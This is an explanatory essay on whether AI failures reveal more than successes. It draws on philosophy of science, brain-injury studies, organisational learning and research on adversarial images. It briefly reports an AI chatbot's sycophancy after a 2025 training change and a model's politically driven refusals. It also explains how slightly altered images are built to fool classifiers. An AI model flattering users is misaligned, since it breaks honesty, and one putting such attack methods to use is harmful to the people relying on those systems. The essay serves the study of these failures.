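# Whether AI failures teach more than AI successes

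## Why a failure might reveal more than a success

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Developers choose a training goal and a body of data, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well. The developers do not write the rules that produce the output. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and further training then pushes its answers towards what people want. Trained networks often work very well, but they come with no description of how they work, so people have to infer one from a network's behaviour or from what goes on inside it.

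Researchers often say that an AI system's failures are the best evidence of what it is, such as when a slightly altered image fools it, an oddly worded prompt gets past its refusals, or it gets an easy question wrong. The philosophy of science offers a respectable argument for this view. But the view conflates at least three things a failure could teach: how a system computes, what it pursues and how to repair it.

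Explaining a failure and fixing it can be separate tasks, even in simple arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of language models, the newest of them from 2025, on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. This is a clue to how the model computes, because it fits the way its software cuts digits into groups of three before the network processes them. The best fix in the study didn't depend on that clue. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code made far fewer mistakes, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Neither result is evidence about what the models pursue. A better case for that is the April 2025 change to ChatGPT's training that made it more sycophantic, described in *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown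 University research centre. OpenAI withdrew the change and revised the training objective. One could read the flattery as a sign of the model's learned objective (the goal that best describes what a trained system pursues, which may differ from the goal it was trained on), or as a habit of phrasing with no goal behind it.

### Failure by which standard

A failure here is behaviour that falls short of a stated standard, and a success is behaviour that meets it. The same output can be both. A flattering answer succeeds if the standard is that users like it and fails if the standard is honesty.

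Even addition problems need a rule for marking answers. Bie and colleagues removed commas from the answers and then looked for the right string of digits. When the true sum was 1234, this rule marked "1 234" wrong and "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" right. People in many countries write a space between the thousands and the hundreds, so "1 234" is a capability failure (a wrong or missing answer on a task the system was meant to be able to do) only because of the rule, and nobody would learn anything about addition from it.

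The network does the same thing whichever rule the marker applies, so failing can't in itself be what makes some failures informative.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model always answered YES, so it was right 600 times and wrong 600 times. Someone who saw only the right answers would think it reasoned flawlessly, while someone who saw only the wrong ones might conclude that it had logic backwards. The habit of answering YES is visible only when the right and wrong answers are compared, which is why failed runs need a comparison group of successful ones.

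### What a success leaves open

The usual argument that failures reveal more starts from underdetermination, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and you can't tell which from the total. A correct answer from an AI system is often ambiguous in the same way. The system may have used a general method, remembered the answer from its training data, or followed a shortcut that happens to work on this question.

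A failure can at least rule something out. Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* bases its account of science on the asymmetry that a particular observation can contradict a universal statement, but no number of them can prove one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the stock example that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white". Similarly, one wrong sum refutes "this model adds correctly whatever the numbers", while a thousand right ones do not prove it. The wrong sum refutes only a claim about performance, though, and more is needed to support a claim about mechanism.

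A good test score can hide differences between machine learning models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, varying only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

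The same happened with models meant for clinics. The team trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Their accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right) on every familiar camera, but their calibration differed on the new one.

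The classifiers are old now, but the reasoning still holds. It is slightly different from the claim that failures reveal more. A new test separated the 50 models, and the better scores on it distinguished them as much as the worse ones did. The models also differed on the standard test, where any two of them gave different answers on about 16% of the images, but the average score hid this.

### What a failure leaves open

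Decades before Popper's book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why it is hard to refute a single hypothesis. A physicist can get a prediction from a hypothesis only by combining it with many other assumptions, including ones about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns only that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong. Duhem's example was Newton's theory that light consists of small projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speed of light and found the opposite. Duhem argued that this result showed Newton's system as a whole was wrong, but not that light doesn't consist of projectiles, because the error might lie in some other assumption, such as how water acts on them.

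So underdetermination affects both confirmed and failed predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem "contrastive" for confirmed predictions, which also confirm rival theories, and "holist" for failed ones, which don't show which belief to give up.

Popper accepted that one can always evade a refutation, for instance by adding a convenient assumption, so he proposed a rule of method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an added assumption is legitimate if it yields new predictions that could themselves fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, assumed there was an unseen planet, calculated its position and found Neptune. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist.

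According to CSET, an AI failure can come from the training data, the training goal, the network's design, the software around the network or the context of the conversation. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) divides the production of a single reply into stages: the software cuts the text into pieces, the network scores possible next pieces, a selection rule picks one, and the reply so far becomes part of the input. A wrong output can start at any of these stages. The same work warns that a failure does not by itself prove that a network of that design could never do the task.

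But AI researchers are better off than physicists here. Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms in the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one by one. An AI system can be at least partly taken apart like a watch. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1, users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. According to CSET, the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the network and ran it without the company's software around it. The idea that this software caused the refusals was an extra assumption like the one that led to Neptune's discovery, since it led to a new prediction that came true. The network itself is much harder to take apart than the software around it.

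### A worked example

Suppose a model adds either by a general algorithm, the column-by-column method taught at school, or by a patchwork of shortcuts that covers common cases. In this invented example, the two explanations are equally likely before any test. The algorithm would get 99% of ordinary sums right and the patchwork 98%. On sums with long carries, where a 1 has to travel across several columns, the algorithm would get 95% right and the patchwork 20%.

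The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one explanation than under the other. The new odds are the starting odds times this ratio. The starting odds here are one to one, so the new odds equal the ratio.

| Result | Probability under the algorithm | Probability under shortcuts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum, right | 99% | 98% | 1.01 to 1 for the algorithm | 50.3% |
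| Ordinary sum, wrong | 1% | 2% | 2 to 1 for shortcuts | 67% |
| Long carry, right | 95% | 20% | 4.75 to 1 for the algorithm | 83% |
| Long carry, wrong | 5% | 80% | 16 to 1 for shortcuts | 94% |

On either kind of sum, a wrong answer moves the odds further than a right one, as the advocates of failures claim. But the kind of sum matters more. A right answer on a long-carry sum is better evidence than a wrong answer on an ordinary sum, and it would take more than 150 ordinary right answers in a row to match it. The long-carry sum is a diagnostic test because the rival explanations predict different results on it, so successes are informative too. Two right answers on long-carry sums, if the sums are independent, give odds of about 23 to 1 for the algorithm, which is stronger evidence than the single failure.

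The advantage of failures on the diagnostic test also depends on the numbers. A result is more telling the less probable one of the explanations makes it, and a failure under the algorithm (5%) is less probable than a success under shortcuts (20%). Suppose instead that the algorithm gets only 60% of the long carries right and the shortcuts get 5%. Now a success favours the algorithm 12 to 1, while a failure favours shortcuts by only about 2.4 to 1. Popper's refutation is the extreme case in the other direction. If the algorithm never makes a mistake, a failure has probability zero under it, so a single failure rules the algorithm out.

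Duhem's worry fits into the same arithmetic. Go back to the table and suppose that the marking software wrongly rejects one right answer in five. A long-carry failure now has a probability of 24% under the algorithm and 84% under shortcuts, and the ratio drops from 16 to 3.5. A success has 76% and 16%, which is still 4.75 to 1. Faults that turn right answers into wrong ones weaken the evidence from failures and leave the evidence from successes alone, so with a marker this bad the success is the more informative result. (Faults in the other direction, such as lucky guesses or answers leaked into the training data, do the reverse.)

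### The same test on real models

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) ran something close to this experiment. Language models write a sum from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The team proposed that models look just one column ahead and guess when that column adds up to 9.

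They calculated that this shortcut would get the first digit of ordinary three-digit sums right 97.4% of the time. Depending on whether the prompt included a solved example, Gemma-7B, a small Google model, scored 97.1% or 98.0%, and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, scored 94.6% or 97.5%. A careful algorithm with occasional slips would produce the same scores, so the close match doesn't show that the models use the shortcut. The team then wrote sets of 100 sums for each carry pattern. When looking ahead one column was enough, both models got at least 99% of first digits right. When the tens added up to 9 and the units produced a carry, Mistral fell to 77% and Gemma to 81%. When the tens added up to 9 and the units produced no carry, Mistral scored 71% and Gemma 86%.

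The failures occurred exactly where the shortcut predicts, which is strong evidence against a clean general algorithm. But the successes in the same sets are evidence against the shortcut as stated. A model that ignored the units would average 50% over the two hard sets, because any bias towards "carry" that helped on one would hurt equally on the other. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must have used the units to some extent. The 97.4% is also a weaker match than it looks, because it assumes the nineteen possible column sums are equally common. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the shortcut's expected score is nearer 95%. The most likely explanation is a lookahead that fades with distance, which can be identified only by considering the right and wrong answers together.

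Long carries may not be the diagnostic test for every model, either. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose developers publish its training data. The test included sums with a carry running through every column and "carry distractors", whose digits suggest carrying but contain no long chain. A shortcut that carries too readily might get the long chains right and the distractors wrong. Memorisation is another problem. Dalton searched the published data from the later stages of training for the 98 different four-digit sums in the test and found only one, 9999 + 1, whose carry runs through all four columns. A model that had memorised that answer would get it right without any algorithm, and an experimenter who relied on the worked example's percentages might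 then credit it with one.

### Tools for looking inside

Researchers can study a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity, which researchers can record. A **feature** is a pattern in this activity that stands for something, such as a word, a place or a kind of request. Features overlap because a network stores more of them than it has dimensions (superposition), so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) did this for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a fill-in-the-blank task. One feature was on average about 56 times more active in the 61 failed trials than in the 239 successful ones. This difference doesn't show that the feature caused the failures. Swapping one phrase in the sentence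 for another changed accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, so the feature may only have tracked a phrase associated with failure.

A **probe** is a simple statistical model that tries to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes to read the final digit of a sum while Gemma and Mistral were writing the first. The probes were right at most 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, which is consistent with the weak use of the units in the models' answers. Probes can also show that a model has the right information even when its answer is wrong. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a model that miscounted repeated items had the right count inside it, but one block of the network, reacting to the format of the prompt, overwrote it with a fixed wrong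 number. That detailed analysis used a single prompt per condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

An **attribution graph** is a partial map of the features that led a model to its answer on a single prompt. Its points are the features active on that prompt, and its links estimate how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Researchers can draw one for a right answer as easily as for a wrong one. The map leaves out any computation the method could not express as features.

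An **intervention** changes something inside a model, or in its training, to test whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. This is a stricter test than a probe, since information can be present without the model using it. Dalton's probes could read carries from Olmo's activity. Dalton then took pairs of sums that differed in one carry and copied activity from one into the other, which should have changed a single digit of the answer. None of the 64 attempts produced the predicted answer. A more elaborate method, which learns which part of the activity to swap, produced it 1.6% of the time at an early training stage and 12.5% at the final one. Duhem's problem applies to failed interventions too. Dalton may have changed the wrong place, the carry may be spread across the network in a form these methods can't move, or the model may not add with carries at all.

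## The same claim in two older fields: brain injury and rocket launches

Neuropsychologists were drawing conclusions from failures long before anyone built a language model. They could not choose where to intervene in a human brain, but strokes, head injuries and operations damaged different parts of different patients' brains. In cognitive neuropsychology, which began in the 1960s, researchers use what these patients can and can't do to work out the parts of a normal mind.

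An early example comes from memory research, where the dominant theory in the 1960s was that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients relevant to this theory. One, a man known as HM, could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat back six digits in order. This is a **single dissociation**, in which a patient does badly on one task and normally, or at least much better, on another.

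HM's case was consistent with the theory. If long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs, plus something more, he could have lost only the extra part. A single dissociation can also mean just that one task is harder. Chater and Ganis point out in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (1991) that many people can walk normally but hardly run, though both use the same parts of the body.

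The second patient, KF, had the reverse pattern after a severe head injury. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet his long-term learning was normal. HM and KF together form a **double dissociation**, in which each of two patients fails at a task the other can do. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice recalled telling the colleague who first described KF to him that such a case was "theoretically impossible". The evidence shifted support towards theories with another route into long-term memory.

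KF's success at forming long-term memories undermined the old theory. A patient with poor short-term memory who also couldn't form long-term memories would have fitted it perfectly. KF's poor short-term memory mattered because it made normal learning surprising.

Even a double dissociation needs careful definition. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two patients have damage to the same system. The one with mild damage scores 90% on task A and 70% on task B, while the one with severe damage scores 20% and 40%. The first patient does better on A than on B and the second does the opposite, but the second is worse than the first on both tasks. Shallice therefore argued for comparing the patients on each task. If the first patient scores higher on task A and the second scores higher on task B, different amounts of damage to one system can't explain the result, as long as more damage never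 improves performance.

### What the inference has to assume

*On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (Caramazza, 1986) sets out the assumptions needed to draw any conclusions about normal minds from HM and KF. Modularity assumes that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, so an injury can knock out one and spare the rest. Universality assumes that all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way. If that were false, HM and KF might have had different kinds of memory before their injuries. Transparency assumes that damage removes or impairs parts without creating new ones. If the surviving parts formed a new system, a patient's errors would be evidence about that system, not the normal one.

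Glymour (1994) formalizes these ideas in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*. He represents a normal mind as a diagram of components and connections that everybody shares, and an injured mind as the same diagram with pieces deleted. How much patients can reveal about the diagram depends on what researchers assume about it beforehand.

Other methods in psychology don't need transparency, and its critics object that brains reorganise after injury. When a stroke damages the region that normally handles written words, for example, scans often show more activity than usual in the matching region on the other side of the brain. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, reply that the function may have moved there, or that the patient may be relying on a weaker pathway that already existed. Neither possibility involves a new component.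 They argue that nobody has yet shown that reorganisation makes the mind work in a substantially different way, though they also think current scanning studies can't settle the question.

The assumptions don't hold equally well for AI. Universality is unlikely to hold even for near-identical networks, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with image classifiers. Transparency matters when a researcher deletes part of a network. But an ordinary wrong answer comes from an undamaged network, so it is more like a slip by a healthy person than like KF's memory loss.

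### Back-up strategies and the best explanation

A double dissociation can mislead even if all three assumptions hold. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines that bodies are invisible and that someone tries to work out their parts from two tasks, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. People normally do both standing up and with their dominant hand. A person who injures that hand can't write but can pick fruit with the other one. A person who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. That is a double dissociation, yet healthy people use the same parts for both tasks. It arises because people with either injury have a back-up strategy for only one of the tasks.

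Davies notes that a back-up strategy need not violate transparency, since the patient may just be using existing parts in a new way. The observer would also be right to conclude that the body has at least two parts that can fail separately, but wrong to think that one is for writing and the other for picking fruit.

Chater and Ganis had earlier made a different objection, using a small electronic memory circuit with seven components. The circuit is roughly an input gate followed by a storage loop. It can repeat a stream of inputs as they arrive, or hold on to one input and keep producing it, and both tasks use both parts. They worked out what would happen if they cut each wire or broke each component in various ways. Five of these lesions ruined only the repeating, nine ruined only the holding, and sixteen ruined both. It would be natural but wrong to infer from these results that the circuit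 has one module for repeating, another for holding and a switch between them.

Davies accepts that a double dissociation always has other possible explanations, but replies that this is just the underdetermination common to all science. On this account, neuropsychologists look for the best explanation of all the evidence, and never relied on a special rule for inferring separate modules from double dissociations. A double dissociation shifts support between theories, as KF's case did. Chater comes close to this position, granting that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

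The dispute is mostly about how good the rival explanations are, which depends on which rivals people have thought of. Davies describes an artificial neural network that the psychologist David Plaut built to simulate reading aloud by way of meaning. Removing 20% of the connections that carried information forward from the letters severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in a loop that refined the meaning impaired concrete words more. Yet the network used all of these connections for both kinds of word. Davies's defence still holds, because such models add possible explanations without changing the method of choosing the best one. But they make separate modules a less obvious explanation when the system under study is itself a neural network.

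### Whether organisations learn more from failed launches

Management researchers have asked whether organisations do better after a failure. Their question is about repair, since an organisation can improve by fixing whatever destroyed its last rocket without learning much else about rockets.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. Their data, as summarised in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. They used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how the probability of a failed launch changed with other quantities, mainly the organisation's numbers of past successes and failures. Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference.

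The model also allowed past experience to lose value over time. By this measure, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures a year later, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from how well earlier launches predicted later ones, not from tests of what the engineers remembered.

Desai uses the space shuttle as an example in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and there was little follow-up. In early 2003, foam also broke off Columbia, and the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost. A major investigation then recommended 29 changes. The successful Atlantis flight already contained a warning about the foam, so the Columbia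 disaster mostly added a reason to investigate.

### Learning from failure in random data

The regression itself may be flawed. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. (They chose 1% to match liver transplants. Rocket launches failed about nine times as often.) They then ran the standard regression, which predicts each result from the number of successes and failures so far. In one simulated series with six failures, each past failure seemed to cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, and each past success seemed to raise it by 0.014 points. Both estimates were statistically significant, even though past results had no effect in the simulation.

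To see why, we can group the attempts by how many failures came before them. The first group ends with the first failure, which was attempt 11 in the series above, so it contains ten successes and then a failure. The second group ends with the second failure, and so on. Every group except the last must consist of zero or more successes followed by one failure, because each failure ends a group.

Within a group, the number of past failures stays fixed while the number of past successes rises. The group's only failure comes when the number of past successes is highest, so a line fitted to the group slopes upwards, as if successes caused failure. The regression estimates the effect of past successes with the number of past failures held fixed, so its estimate is roughly an average of these slopes, and successes appear harmful.

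But the true chance of failure never changes. The counts of past successes and past failures both grow over the series, so if successes raise the predicted risk, another quantity has to lower it. The only other quantity in the model is the number of past failures, so the regression gives it a negative effect, which looks like learning from failure.

The usual significance test then makes this look more certain than it is. The test works only if the influence of past chance events fades, but a running total retains all of them permanently (econometricians call this the unit root problem). The regression therefore passes the conventional 5% threshold far more than 5% of the time even when no real relationship exists.

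Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch data, and they warn that the additional variables in a real study may reduce the problem. So Madsen and Desai could still be right. But if the standard regression tends to show learning from failure whether or not there is any, that result is only weak evidence of learning. The 89% and 34% come from an extension of the same model, so I expect the same doubt applies to them.

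The flaw doesn't determine every result, though. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (Staats and Gino, 2013) used the same kind of counts for 71 heart surgeons and more than 6,500 procedures. It found that surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other people's failures than from other people's successes. The finding about surgeons' own records goes against the bias in the simulation, so it is harder to attribute to that bias.

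### Liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder also examined liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. The standard regression again showed learning from failure. When they replaced the real deaths with random ones, it showed about twice as much learning.

The alternative test looks only at a fixed number of recent attempts and never includes counts of both successes and failures. On simulated data, it detected no learning when there was none and estimated about the right amount when the simulation included some. On some 111,600 real transplants, it found no evidence of learning. After a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a usual risk of a little over 1%. That estimate is imprecise, and earlier deaths, up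 to ten transplants back, had no clear association with the outcome.

This is some evidence against quick learning, but weaker evidence against slow learning. Centres averaged about nine days between transplants, so ten transplants cover roughly three months. A centre that took a year to change its procedures after a death could have learned a lot without the test detecting it.

Later studies of heart surgery are mixed too. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) found that recent failures harmed later performance, though less so in teams whose members knew each other. *Giving up learning from failures?* (Lee and Park, 2024) found that 307 surgeons in California learned from their failures up to a threshold and then stopped.

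### Studying only the survivors

Studying successes alone can still mislead. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) shows that people who look only at surviving firms can come to believe that risky practices improve performance when they don't.

Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn a 5% return. Another 100 firms take a big risk, and half of them earn 15% while the other half lose 5%. The average return is 5% in both groups. But the firms that lost money close down. Anyone who studies the remaining 150 will find that the risk-takers earn three times as much as the cautious firms, and may wrongly conclude that taking big risks raises returns on average.

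Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought someone would also need these traits to fail spectacularly.

Studying only the failures would be no better. In the invented example, all 50 firms that closed had taken the risk, so a researcher with only their records might conclude that risk-taking ruins companies.

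## Images altered to fool a classifier

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier may fail to recognise a car in an altered photograph, even though a person still can. Researchers have been trying to explain this failure of neural networks since 2013.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the failure in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose that class. They succeeded with every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, one of the best image classifiers of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich".

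This was surprising because the networks were accurate on new images, and people had assumed that such a network would also be right about anything almost identical to an image it already got right. Results with random noise seemed to support that assumption. On handwritten digits, 51% of the answers were still right when noise made the digits barely readable, but none were right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

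Altered images could also fool a network trained on different images, so their effect wasn't just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the digit images. When they altered images to fool one network and then enlarged the changes somewhat, the images also fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

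The failure refuted a common assumption about accurate networks, and its transfer between networks ruled out the simplest explanation, that the fault was peculiar to one network. Neither finding explained much about the cause. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial images are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as there is a fraction close to every number.

### Many small changes that add up

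Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks were too linear. In a linear model, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a change η to the image adds w·η to the score. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best attack changes every pixel by ε, raising pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average magnitude of the weights.

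Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight has size 0.1, and each pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. Each pixel adds 0.001 to the score, but together they add 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1. This explains why networks can cope with random noise but not with much smaller changes designed to fool them.

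Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on deep networks too. Their attack treats the network as linear around the image and changes the image in a single step. On handwritten digits, it caused errors 99.9% of the time in a linear classifier and 89.4% of the time in a deeper network. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, so adversarial images fill broad regions rather than scattered points.

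Researchers also had a partial fix long before anyone agreed on the cause. Adding adversarial examples to the training data, now called adversarial training, cut the deeper network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The success of a one-step attack is only modest evidence for linearity, since a small step along the slope raises the error of any smooth function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity more directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible inputs and change slope at the borders between regions. If the linear explanation were exactly true, an image and its adversarial version would share a region. They didn't, and there were more borders in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact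 linearity, but it doesn't rule out a looser version of the explanation, because a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight.

The looser version explains how small changes add up, but it still doesn't explain why a trained network gives so much weight to things people can't see.

### Real patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. The paper argues that a network gives these patterns weight because they help it classify images correctly.

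Suppose there are two classes of images, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a function f(x) measures how strongly an image x shows some pattern. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. Ilyas and colleagues call useful patterns that are not robust "non-robust features". I will call them fragile patterns, because they are patterns in the images, not patterns of activity inside a network.

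The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. For each training image, the researchers picked a class at random, altered the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that any person would call a cat might now be labelled "truck". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. The same experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, gave 87.9%.

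If the alterations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second one would have learned nothing about ordinary images from them. But Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations might also add faint traces of the patterns people use, and found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

A second version of the experiment deals with this objection. Each class had one fixed wrong label, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "dog". The network trained on these labels still got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Discussion and Author Responses*, faint traces of visible patterns can't account for this, because a network that learned those patterns would call ordinary cats dogs.

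The images may not need altering. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too did well on ordinary images. Wallace therefore saw the original result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something similar was happening in both experiments. Suppose a mediocre model labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A second model trained on that mistake can learn that green suggests a frog, which helps it recognize real frogs. A model's mistakes can therefore contain some of the knowledge behind its right answers.

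### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples are mere defects, although the title of the other 2019 paper suggests that none are. The usual attack changes an image in whatever way raises the network's score for the wrong class, which may include adding patterns that all networks learn. Nakkiran instead searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels.

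| Result on CIFAR-10 | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is below chance because the new network learned the visible patterns along with their wrong labels. It learned nothing useful about ordinary images from Nakkiran's alterations.

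Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after training on data in which one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule solves this task and still works after huge changes to the pixels. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled by tiny changes to almost every test image, while one trained for a single pass through the data was robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results, but replied that their point was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, not that adversarial examples can't be bugs.

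How common each kind is depends on the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the 2019 experiments and sorted adversarial images using four extra networks that differed from the target only in their random starting points. They took an alteration to have changed a real pattern if it also changed the extra networks' outputs, and counted it as a bug otherwise. A sizeable share of the images from weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed real patterns.

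After a slight flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, images from the usual attack kept their wrong class 95% of the time, while images designed not to fool other networks went back to the right class 86% of the time.

This method relies on networks learning the same patterns from different starting points. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers show that this can't be assumed, and Crawford and colleagues accept that it may fail where training runs vary a lot. Still, Duhem's problem applies here too, because a single adversarial image doesn't reveal why it fools the classifier, and extra networks were needed to reduce the problem.

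Crawford and colleagues also challenged another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues had filtered a training set to remove the fragile patterns, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this in 2026 with a fairly strong attack, the network classified only 2.0% of the altered images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the filtered set still contained fragile patterns.

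### Features that overlap

Fragile patterns explain what an attack changes in the image, but not what then happens inside the network. The third explanation starts from superposition, which makes a network's features overlap.

A layer of 20 units produces 20 numbers, so one can picture its activity as a point in a 20-dimensional space and each feature as a direction. Only 20 directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores 100 features in that layer has to let them overlap. This usually does little harm, because only a few features are active on any one input.

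Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ for how active it is. The layer's activity is then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network measures how far h points along vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), where the sum runs over every feature i other than j.

The first term is what the network needs. The sum is **interference**, the false signal from other active features. Each term in the sum is proportional to an overlap vⱼ·vᵢ.

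Suppose a target feature overlaps 100 others by 0.1 each. If an attacker nudges each of the others by 0.05, each nudge adds 0.005 to the target's reading, and together they add 0.5. Nudging the target alone by 0.05 would add only a tenth as much. An ordinary input might activate only two of the 100, at a strength of 1, and cause interference of 0.2. A network could learn to ignore any reading below, say, 0.3, which would filter out the interference from ordinary inputs but not from the attack.

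The tenfold advantage assumes a limit on each nudge separately. Many experiments instead limit the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. By that measure, 100 nudges of 0.05 are the same size as a single nudge of 0.5 to the target, and both would move the target equally far. The best attack would combine the two and move the target by about 0.71, so interference would still help the attacker, but by around 40%.

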